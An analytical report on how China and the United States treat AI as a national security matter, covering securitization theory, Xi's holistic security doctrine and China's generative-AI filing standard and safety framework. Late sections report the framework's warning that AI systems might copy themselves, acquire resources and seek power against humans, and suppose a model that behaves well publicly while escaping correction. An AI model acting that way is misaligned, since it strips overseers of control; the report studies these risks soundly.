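# How China and the United States treat AI as a national security matter

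## What it means to treat AI as a security matter

China and the United States, the two leading builders of artificial intelligence (AI), both treat it as a matter of national security. China places AI under the "holistic national security concept", a doctrine Xi Jinping announced in 2014 that joins political, economic, technological and many other kinds of security under Communist Party leadership. In the United States, the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and two directives in June 2026, one of which rescinded the 2024 memorandum. Officials in both countries talk about getting ahead of the other, and about dangers that would hit both at once, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen. It is much harder to tell from their speeches whether they would give up anything in the race, or in political control at home,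 to reduce those dangers.

Calling an issue a security matter often allows officials to keep documents secret, skip consultation or give orders that would otherwise need a new law.

### Securitization

Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for the process in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival, and measures outside normal politics become acceptable. Ole Wæver developed the idea in the late 1980s, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) breaks the theory into five components: a speaker, or "securitizing actor"; a referent object, which the speaker wants to protect and which may be a state, a ruling party or the whole of humanity; a claim that something threatens the survival of that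 object; an audience that accepts the claim; and room for exceptional measures, meaning powers that ordinary rule-making would not allow or would slow down.

A 2024 recommendation on AI has most of these parts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The commission is the speaker, the United States is the referent object, the danger is that China develops AGI first, and Congress is the audience. The recommendation is only a "securitizing move". It would become securitization if Congress accepted the argument and set aside ordinary rules to develop AGI.

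Securitization theory treats security talk as a speech act. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares it to a bet or a promise, where saying the words is itself an act. An analyst can therefore study securitization without deciding whether the threat is real, since a government might securitize an AI threat that does not exist or never securitize one that does. Wæver preferred less security and more politics, because security talk tends to close down argument.

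Securitization theory is weakest on the audience. By the 1998 definition, an issue becomes securitized only when the audience accepts it as a security issue, but the book gives little guidance on who the audience is or how to recognise acceptance. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) collects many criticisms on this point, and Wæver has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition. The paper gives the example of Tony Blair, who in 2003 failed to persuade the British public of the case for invading Iraq but won the vote he needed in Parliament. It calls Parliament the "enabling audience", meaning the audience that can give the speaker the power to act.

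### When the thing to protect is humanity

Buzan and Wæver extended the theory in 2009 to cases in which the thing said to be in danger is larger than any state or region. They called this macrosecuritization and proposed four examples: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "global war on terror". In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statement as macrosecuritization because it presents humanity as in danger and calls for urgent action beyond ordinary risk management.

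Macrosecuritization has much less legal backing than securitization within a state. Juha Vuori, a Finnish professor of international politics, explains in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that most states have written national emergencies into legislation, so declaring one gives officials new powers. An international declaration of a climate emergency, by contrast, mostly records that people think the problem is serious. Vuori adds that a state that speaks for humanity is also bidding for a leading position among the powers, and other states may decline to follow.

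China has been selective about which issues it treats as security threats. Vuori looked for Chinese official arguments that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity and found none, although Beijing opposes the weapons and calls for their abolition. Chinese leaders have handled climate change more as international politics than as national security. But they took up the war on terror in September 2001 and relabelled unrest in Xinjiang as terrorism, having previously called it counter-revolution and separatism.

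The two governments have lately sounded quite different on AI in international forums. At a UN Security Council meeting, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Chinese official raised worries about AI arms races and misuse by terrorists. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same meeting that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. These statements are some evidence of each government's attitude to the UN, but weaker evidence of how either regulates its own laboratories, because speeches at the UN don't bind companies.

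### Whether the theory fits China

The main criticism of securitization theory here is that Europeans developed it at the end of the Cold War and scholars have mostly applied it to liberal democracies. In a democracy, a leader who wants to break the rules has to persuade a parliament or voters who could refuse. Leaders of a one-party state with a censored press seem to have nobody they need to persuade, and perhaps few rules that constrain them.

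Vuori's *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (2008) clarifies what "audience" and "special politics" mean in non-democratic systems, using examples from China. People perform speech acts in every society, so the basic grammar of securitisation should apply across political systems, though its purposes vary. Vuori separates five: putting an issue on the agenda, justifying future acts, deterring an opponent, controlling subordinates, and justifying past acts or keeping an old security label in use. Much Chinese security talk serves purposes other than getting permission to break rules. The relevant audience is whoever can supply what the speaker wants, and for a central government that may well be its own officials.

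This is a decent reply, but the more purposes security talk can serve, the easier it becomes to find securitization everywhere. Vuori warns against stretching the concept this way.

Nyman (2023), in *Towards a global security studies*, raises a different objection. After reading 140 key Chinese texts from 1926 to 2022, Nyman concludes that the Chinese concept of security differs from the one in Western textbooks in two lasting ways. The object to be protected is the party-state rather than the state, and the threats are not mainly foreign. If that is right, Chinese officials could securitize AI without mentioning a foreign enemy. They might, for example, consider a chatbot a sufficient threat if it contradicts the Party's account of its own history.

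Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) applies the theory to Chinese AI policy. Zeng argues that the central government securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, firms, intellectuals and the general public. These groups are the audience that the theory requires. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the needs of regime security and rivalry with other great powers make the message persuasive. Zeng also warns that security talk, though it helps convince people at home, could make the AI sector inward-looking and nationalistic, and so damage the industry it was supposed to build.

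According to Bartley (2025), *China's AI Development Trajectory*, the mobilization only partly worked. The national AI plan of 2017 told local governments to build AI industries and parks. They did so, but they often put local economic gain ahead of the centre's aims. Local officials accepted the security label and used it for their own ends. Beijing began to tighten central coordination in 2022, and in July 2025 Xi criticised local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries. The government had aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put the real figure at about 30%. Bartley counts the tighter coordination as further securitization, a looser use of the word than that of 1998, because ordinary central planning can also tighten.

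Zeng's warning about damage to the industry now looks less secure. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the arrival of ChatGPT made Beijing fear losing both the technological competition and ideological control. The government responded by regulating generative AI while also promoting domestic development. The technical success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused alarm in the United States. Security politics did not stop Chinese firms from building strong models, though it may have hurt them in other ways.

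### Threat logic and risk logic

Later scholars distinguished two ways governments can treat something as a security issue. Under a threat logic, officials identify an enemy to defeat, stress urgency, and justify secrecy or unusual powers as necessary for survival. Under a risk logic, officials look for conditions that could lead to harm, measure them, and add precautions and safety margins. There may be no enemy, and the work is ongoing because nobody expects to eliminate the risk.

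Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested the distinction on 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They coded passages by theme and compared documents, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was set up to advise the president and Congress. The report mentions China 696 times.

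| Share of all coded passages | Commission report, 2019 | Executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The gap is large but has several possible explanations. A national security commission has a different job from a White House drafting rules for civilian agencies. The two documents also come from different administrations, though Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider their evidence for a partisan pattern inconclusive. Counting themes measures vocabulary and cannot show which duties anyone enforced.

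On the whole, they prefer the risk logic because it leaves more room for cooperation between rivals. But a government that manages risk permanently can make insecurity feel normal and get people used to surveillance.

They also include a category for ordinary regulation that makes no security argument. The 2023 order required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on training and test results. Pharmaceutical and aviation companies have comparable duties, which can be defended without invoking a threat to national survival. A binding AI safety rule is therefore not automatically a sign of securitization.

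### Anquan and catastrophic risk

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which causes translation problems throughout this subject. Nyman notes that in everyday use it often brings to mind crime or workplace safety standards, while the longer phrase *guojia anquan* means national security and entered policy documents only in the late 1970s. English-speaking AI specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing harm, from AI security, which means protecting the systems from theft and attack. In Chinese documents, "AI *anquan*" can mean either of these, or national security.

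The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, points out that this ambiguity often makes it unclear which kind of extreme risk a Chinese speaker means. The choice of English word can also mislead. "AI safety" can make a censorship requirement sound like laboratory testing, and "AI security" can obscure that a passage is about machines escaping human control. The hazards a document lists are therefore usually a better guide to its meaning than the word in its title. For example, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released standards in March 2025 in the name of AI safety that include practices of Party information control.

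In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk of very large-scale harm from AI. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or from loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct.

### The claim, and how to test it

The claim to test is that China and the United States both put beating rivals and keeping political control ahead of reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so that safety work gives way whenever it conflicts with either goal. A government with these priorities can still fund a good deal of research on dangerous models, and speak sincerely about them, as long as the research doesn't interfere with those goals.

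Nathan Sears comes closest to stating the claim in general terms. His 2023 University of Toronto dissertation asked why great powers fail to act on threats to humanity. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Sears found that when national security dominates the discussion, rivalry pushes major powers to put their own power ahead of humanity's safety. He regarded this as the main reason past attempts at macrosecuritization failed. Because his argument covers great powers in general, it gives a reason to expect them to put power ahead of safety on AI, but it does not show that they have. For China alone, China Media Project comes close to the claim about control, finding that the Party's information regime is part of the safety standards themselves.

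Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells question the general conclusion. A government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons might, for purely national reasons, force developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make everyone else safer too. A government that wants to stop China from copying its best models might force companies to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and that would also keep them away from terrorists. Something similar happened with biological weapons, when states gave up their programmes on national security grounds and only afterwards negotiated a treaty. These are good examples, but in all of them the same policy serves both safety and national advantage, while the claim that safety is subordinated concerns cases where the two conflict.

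*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats American talk of "existential risks" as a competitive strategy, because it casts American technology companies as essential partners in controlling the danger.

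Words alone therefore settle little. Five questions, the same for every text or action of either government, get closer:

1. Does the government name catastrophic risk, or does it speak only of "safety", "security" or "threats" in general?
2. Who is responsible for it? A risk that belongs to no particular office is easy to drop.
3. Are the duties binding or voluntary?
4. Can anyone delay or stop a model on that ground?
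5. What does the government make compulsory instead, in the same text or action?

The fourth question, whether a government can stop a model, matters most because using that power would mean giving up something else for safety. The fifth helps distinguish a low priority on catastrophic risk from a general dislike of regulation. If a government makes everything about AI voluntary, its weak safety rules may reflect that dislike. If it makes content controls or military adoption compulsory but leaves catastrophic risk to voluntary action, it much more clearly ranks catastrophic risk lower. The claim would be seriously weakened if either government had a binding power to stop a model on grounds of catastrophic risk and used it even when doing so significantly hurt its position in the race or its control at home.

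## China's holistic national security concept and where AI sits in it

Xi Jinping announced the holistic national security concept on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Communist Party body that he chairs. Five months earlier, he had written that China needed the Commission because its security institutions were not equipped to defend its sovereignty and interests abroad while protecting political security and social stability at home. Political security here means the security of the Party's rule and of the socialist system. Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025), a reader for the university's Party study groups, opens with Xi's explanation.

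Officials still repeat a formula from the 2014 speech. A 2022 Party text, available through the Washington think tank CSIS, gives it in full: the people's security is the aim; political security is the foundation; economic security is the base; military, cultural and social security are the safeguard; and international security is the support.

This kind of doctrine sets out what officials should treat as a security matter and what they should protect first. Chinese regulators are supposed to have it in mind when they write rules that bind companies. The doctrine itself puts no duty on any company, so it can't show whether China would stop a dangerous model.

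### How AI got onto the list

Xi named eleven kinds of security in 2014, including political, military, economic, technological and nuclear security. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, later published a chart of sixteen, reprinted in the European Values Center's *Security with Chinese Characteristics in the New Era*. The State Council Information Office's *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the Chinese cabinet's press office, lists twenty. The list now includes food, finance, outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions, along with politics, territory and the military. AI is nineteenth, between biology and data. The 2014 formula named military, cultural and social security as safeguards, and officials have since added science and technology.

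The government had linked AI to national security well before this. China's State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the national AI plan, called AI a new focus of international competition. It said the main developed countries saw AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their national security, and it aimed to give China a first-mover advantage. The passage treats AI as a source of strength that China might lack.

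By 18 November 2021, China's leaders were also treating AI as something to secure. On that day the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Party, reviewed a National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025. The official readout, Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2021), calls for faster improvement in governing biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and "人工智能安全", which Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021) translates as "artificial intelligence security". The phrase comes late in the readout, in a sentence that begins with controlling Covid-19. The readout puts political security first, which covers state power, the political system and ideology.

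According to the European Values Center, China has never published its national security strategy. Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* describes the 2025 white paper as the first devoted to national security. Unlike the white paper, the 2021 readout has no numbered list of domains, but it shows that the leadership already considered AI a security problem. The government published the longer list in May 2025, but party study materials may have printed it earlier, so the decision to include AI may also have come earlier.

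Chinese officials deny that a list of twenty security domains is excessive. The white paper rejects "over-securitization", and officials make the same complaint about foreign trade restrictions. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should jointly oppose overstretching national security in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing is in a weak position to accuse others of stretching the concept when it lists AI, data, finance and culture as security domains, though it could argue that it objects to using security as a reason to deny technology to others, while its own list mostly organises work at home.

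### Three meetings on AI, 2023 to 2025

The Central National Security Commission met on 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. According to a news agency story excerpted by OODA Loop, an American security news site, participants called for "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security" and for better security governance of internet data and AI. They also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios".

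Little evidence connects the meeting to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which was published the same day. The worst-case language described China's security situation as a whole, and the meeting approved documents on risk monitoring and on national security education, neither of them specifically about AI. The sentence that mentions AI also mentions political security, which suggests that the leaders were at least partly worried about what chatbots might tell people.

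The Third Plenum of July 2024, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, went further. Its decision on reform committed the Party to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This commitment appears in a passage on public safety, alongside workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. In a separate passage on managing the internet and online opinion, the Party promised better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI.

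A third part of the decision concerns technology as a tool of the security services. *AI Empowerment of National Security*, by the Chinese defence scholar Zhu Qichao, quotes the decision's call to "promote technological empowerment for national security". Zhu notes that existing research tends to see AI either as an instrument of security or as a new threat, and argues for a "holistic" view that joins the two. Most of his examples are uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence, watching borders, supporting military decisions and protecting infrastructure. He also discusses dangers, including opaque decisions and unpredictable behaviour when many AI agents interact, and wants explainable AI and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) to control these dangers.

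The July 2024 commitment is the strongest evidence about safety of the three, because it promises a new oversight system. But it doesn't specify which harms the system should prevent, who should run it or whether it could block a release.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, led by Xi. Such sessions signal priorities but don't make law. The official readout is titled *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (roughly, "Insist on self-reliance, emphasise applications, promote the healthy and orderly development of AI"). Xi said that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technology. He wanted concentrated work on advanced chips and basic software, and told officials to "firmly grasp the initiative" in both developing and governing AI.

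Xi also warned of unprecedented risks and called for laws, ethical guidelines, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Emergency response is notable because it means preparing for something to go wrong despite the rules. It could be useful against a model that helps attackers break into a power grid, or one that its operators can't switch off.

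Like *anquan*, "controllable" (可控) can mean two things. When Xi asked for an "autonomous and controllable" system of AI hardware and software, he meant one that foreign suppliers couldn't cut off. When he asked for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, he meant control over the technology itself. He made this second meaning explicit in Shanghai in July 2026, when he said that AI must always remain under human control.

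The white paper came out less than three weeks after the study session. It warned that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring "unpredictable risks and challenges" and that governance has fallen behind innovation. The passage on AI translated the single word *anquan* as "safety and security" and reported that China had established a regulatory and assessment system for it. That passage did not name any specific hazard, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. So on the first of the five questions, the white paper shows that the government takes AI risk in general seriously, but not that it has catastrophic risk in mind.

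### Which kind of security comes first

The white paper condenses the doctrine into three parts, with the people's security as the purpose, political security as the foundation and national interests as the criterion. Each has priority in some sense, so the doctrine's effect in practice depends heavily on which prevails when they conflict.

The State Council Information Office calls the Party, the people and the country "an inseparable whole" and promises that nobody will succeed in dividing them. A study text from the Chinese Academy of Sciences quotes Xi as placing the people's security at the centre, because national security exists to protect their interests. He calls political security the fundamental guarantee of the people's security and of national interests. He adds that achieving political security and the people's security requires putting national interests first. Xi concludes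 that only the unity of all three can give the people a good life, the Party long-term rule and the country lasting stability.

According to the white paper, without political security China would fragment, national rejuvenation would be impossible and nobody could protect the people's long-term interests. An official who accepts this would protect the Party's rule first whenever the goals seem to conflict, because the other goals are thought to depend on it. The obvious objection is that a government can harm its people to stay in power, and that a harmed population needs some way to object. The doctrine does not allow for this conflict of interests, since it defines the Party's interests and the people's as the same.

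The white paper puts state power first among China's core interests, ahead of sovereignty, territorial integrity and the people's wellbeing. Party rule therefore appears in the ranking twice, as its foundation and as the first of the interests by which officials judge everything else. This means national interests don't work as an independent check either.

To put this ranking into practice, officials must plan security in every other domain from the standpoint of political security and stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. Suppose an AI system caused a deadly failure in a hospital network. Officials would have to repair the system and prevent public anger from turning against the Party. They could often do both, but the two aims would conflict over how much to disclose. A full public account would help other developers avoid the same fault, but it would also help citizens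 work out which officials to blame. The ranking therefore gives officials a standing reason to investigate quietly, though this is an inference, as the white paper contains no such example.

The white paper's second test covers catastrophic risk more readily than the first. Officials should give priority to systemic risks that could delay or derail national rejuvenation, and should prepare for both "black swans" (rare shocks that nobody expects) and "gray rhinos" (large dangers that people see coming and ignore). An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control would qualify. Because this test measures danger by the damage to national rejuvenation, officials could apply it to a threat with no ideological content.

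### Development and security together

Security rules can slow growth, and local officials whose careers depend on growth have good reason to neglect them. The doctrine addresses this conflict with the principle of "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The white paper calls development the "primary task" and security the "top priority", and compares the two to the wings of a bird. The Chinese text states that not developing is the greatest insecurity of all. The official English version is milder, saying that "stagnation leads to insecurity".

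This principle doesn't tell an official what to do when a safety measure would slow growth, but it does make delay a security risk as well. The white paper names AI both as a source of risk and as a technology in which China must become self-reliant. A regulator who wanted to hold back a powerful model for six months would have to answer the objection that falling behind is dangerous too.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which the national legislature approved in March 2026, makes coordinating development and security one of its six guiding principles. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* summarises an explanation by Chen Xiangyang, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with direct ties to the Ministry of State Security. According to Chen, the leadership elevated security to correct officials'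 long-standing tendency to put development first. His explanation fits the behaviour of local governments that built AI parks for their own economic benefit after 2017. He doesn't suggest that security should now always take priority over development.

The political scientist Minxin Pei sees more continuity. His *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis* (2025) compares the Party's proposals for this plan with those for the previous one and finds them substantively similar. In Pei's view, the leadership adopted its security-centred strategy in October 2020, and the new proposal mainly reflects a gloomier outlook on the world outside China. Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* treats the plan as preparation for a sustained struggle, with technological sovereignty, stockpiles and tools for economic retaliation. It counts the April 2025 study session on AI as part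 of that preparation. Pei and Jamestown both see outside pressure as the main driver of the plan. If they are right, the planners are unlikely to accept a large competitive loss for the sake of safety.

The plan also has more on AI safety than its predecessors. The Party's October 2025 proposal, translated by CSET as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), includes a call to build national security capacity in ten emerging fields: cyberspace, data, AI, biology, ecology, nuclear, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low-altitude airspace, where drones fly. China Policy calls these fields "newly designated". Low-altitude airspace is new, but AI was already in the Politburo readout of 2021. Chen, writing about the same ten fields, adds that political security takes precedence over all other domains.

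AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the plan is the first Five-Year Plan to include AI safety. These plans shape budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives across the government. The newsletter also finds that the new plan treats AI mainly as a technology to put to productive use, whereas the previous one treated it as frontier research. The official "AI Plus" initiative aims to spread AI through industry, government and daily life, and more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by mid-2026. Wide use makes safety failures more harmful and gives more ministries and companies a reason to resist delays.

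### Who decides

The white paper describes the Party's leadership over national security as "absolute". The Central National Security Commission, chaired by Xi, makes the main decisions and coordinates the work of other bodies, while the Politburo reviews the national strategy. Ministries carry out the policy in their own fields. China Policy describes the Commission as bringing an ever wider range of policy under central Party control. The growing list of security domains is one way this happens.

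The Cyberspace Administration of China also reports to a second Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs as well. The regulator and that commission's office are one organisation under two names. It began by regulating the internet and online content, so it is well prepared to judge whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, but its expertise in pathogens or software that escapes human control is less obvious. Other ministries cover industry, science and policing.

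The second question was who is responsible for catastrophic risk. In principle the Commission is responsible for every danger on the list, but none of the meetings from 2021 to 2025 gave a named office the job of preventing an AI catastrophe. When everyone shares responsibility for a risk under one very busy chairman, it can easily be neglected.

Centralisation does have an advantage, because if Xi concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, he could stop it without a new law or a favourable court ruling. This gives China an unusually strong capacity to halt a model, but outsiders know very little about when its leaders would use it, because the Commission publishes little beyond short readouts.

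### Room for catastrophic risk, or politics above everything

The doctrine can be read as already having room for AI risks. It covers epidemics, nuclear material and the deep sea, so officials could easily add AI-designed pathogens or loss of control without inventing a new category. Respectable evidence supports this reading. The Third Plenum put AI oversight next to food and drug safety, and the Politburo heard a call for emergency response. Xi has also spoken publicly about keeping AI under human control, but he did so at an international conference, and in the same point of his speech he attacked the overstretching of national security.

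Jude Blanchette, a China specialist then at CSIS, gives a much darker reading in *Ideological Security as National Security*. He argues that the concept is expansionist and has come to "subsume nearly all elements of policymaking". He was introducing an essay by Tang Aijun of the Central Party School, who proposes early-warning mechanisms to detect harmful ideas before they threaten the regime. Xi also wanted early warning for AI. An early-warning system could look for dangerous capabilities or for dissent, and a regulator with limited staff might build the second kind and report that it had built the first. The Ministry of State Security's 2026 warnings about AI, summarised by Cowhig (2026), cover machine-written speech as a danger to Party rule, as well as weapons and espionage.

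Blanchette's reading explains the order of priorities better. Political security came first in the Politburo's instructions of 2021, the Commission's of 2023 and Chen's account of the current plan. The reading is less convincing if it means that Chinese leaders care about AI only as a source of forbidden speech. A large, visible disaster in or near China that killed thousands of people would also damage the Party's authority, so a leadership devoted to its own survival has a strong motive to prevent one.

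They differ when a danger has little political significance. For instance, a model might refuse every sensitive question about Chinese history but give a foreign terrorist useful help with a pathogen. Or it might behave perfectly in public while its developers were losing the ability to correct it. Concern for political security gives officials little reason to look for either problem, and the fear of falling behind gives them a reason not to. If the open-door reading is right, Chinese regulators should sometimes hold back a model that has passed its political checks, either because of its biological or cyberattack capabilities or because its developers could not control it.

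## China's binding content rules and its voluntary AI safety framework

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it has to show the Cyberspace Administration that the model's answers comply with the content rules. It doesn't have to show that the model would be useless to someone building a biological weapon, or that its developers could stop it if it acted in ways they didn't intend. Chinese officials and experts have described both dangers in some detail in a safety framework, but companies don't have to follow it.

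### What a company must do before release

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Safeguarding national security is one of their stated purposes. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only in its own laboratory has nothing to file, however capable the model is. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include nearly every public chatbot, must assess them for safety and file them with the regulator. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation, officials can suspend the service.

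Companies have to complete "filing" before launch, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Despite its name, filing works much like a licence in practice.

The details of the assessment come from TC260, the committee under the Cyberspace Administration that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. In February 2024 it published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which instructed companies to submit a report of their own safety assessment when they file. That document was developed into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute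 of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, which no one is legally required to follow. It has force because regulators and outside assessors can use it to judge a service in the filing process.

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" material, the company must not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters all of it. Assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio or video) by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. They also run software over at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that portion must be clean.

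Next the company prepares to test the model's answers against 31 listed risks. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The minimum for each risk depends on the risk's group.

| Group of risks | Risks in group | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
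|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, or obscenity | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as health, privacy or reputation | 7 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
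| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and check the model's answers by hand, then repeat the test with software. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Assessors then draw at least 300 of the must-refuse questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

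A company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive, because another bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer. These cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

The pass marks apply to the whole sample, not to each risk. If a bank has exactly 2,000 questions and 50 are about inciting subversion, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those, and a model that failed every one could still score 97.5%. It could probably pass the refusal test too, since 300 questions drawn from a bank of the minimum size would include about 12 on subversion and the model can miss 15. The regulator seems very unlikely to accept such a model, so officials' own judgement probably counts for more than the published thresholds, at least on the most political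 subjects.

Once a model is released, companies must also reassess it after every important update, employ monitoring staff, and suspend users who keep entering illegal or unhealthy material. Even a model that runs on a phone needs a keyword library.

### What the test leaves out

None of the 31 risks is about helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, or escaping the developer's control. The closest are promoting terrorism, endangering national security, endangering another person's health, and a catch-all for other content that the law prohibits. An assessor could put a question about growing a pathogen under any of these. Regulators may well ask such questions, and outsiders don't see everything they ask. But a company could follow the standard exactly and still leave the subject out.

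For computer security, the standard requires companies to regularly check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and audit the open-source code they use. They must also watch for malicious inputs and separate the systems that train models from those that serve users. These measures protect models from attackers but don't assess how much a model could help someone carry out an attack.

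Besides censorship, the list includes rules on discrimination, privacy and trade secrets, which make up much of it and would look familiar in most countries. Political risks still get the most attention, and each has twice as many keywords as discrimination.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete intensely and replace their models quickly.

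### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The risks missing from the filing test appear in a series of documents that TC260 has updated every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Research institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei took part.

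Version 2.0 of the framework is a technical document from TC260, not a regulation. The same regulator backs both the framework and the filing system, but has given legal force only to the filing system.

*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists three main changes from the 2024 version. TC260 added a category for AI's wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. It introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on how an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. It also organised its safety advice by stage of a system's life, from research to daily use, instead of giving separate advice to developers, providers and users.

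Most of the frightening scenarios in the 2025 framework weren't new. According to Geopolitechs, the 2024 version already mentioned weapons knowledge and an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. The 2025 version goes into more detail and proposes more countermeasures.

TC260 added a principle of "trustworthy application" and preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the framework's warning that, after sudden leaps in intelligence, AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". The framework calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It doesn't explain how a developer would show that these work on a system that is trying to avoid them. In a commentary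 on the regulator's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new focus on human control a "major leap".

According to the voluntary framework, training data may include basic nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge, and some AI systems can also look up information while they answer, so extremists could use both to design and make weapons. The framework recommends keeping sensitive data from these fields out of training. This is probably its most practical suggestion, because companies already filter their data for political content and could add biology to the same process.

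The framework gives open-source models much more attention than the 2024 version did, with good reason, since Chinese companies publish so many of them. A flaw in a published model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for harmful uses. TC260 offers limited advice on these risks. It calls for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from base models, but this does little about a criminal who has already downloaded one. The 2024 version had already warned that AI could automate cyberattacks and lower the skill they require.

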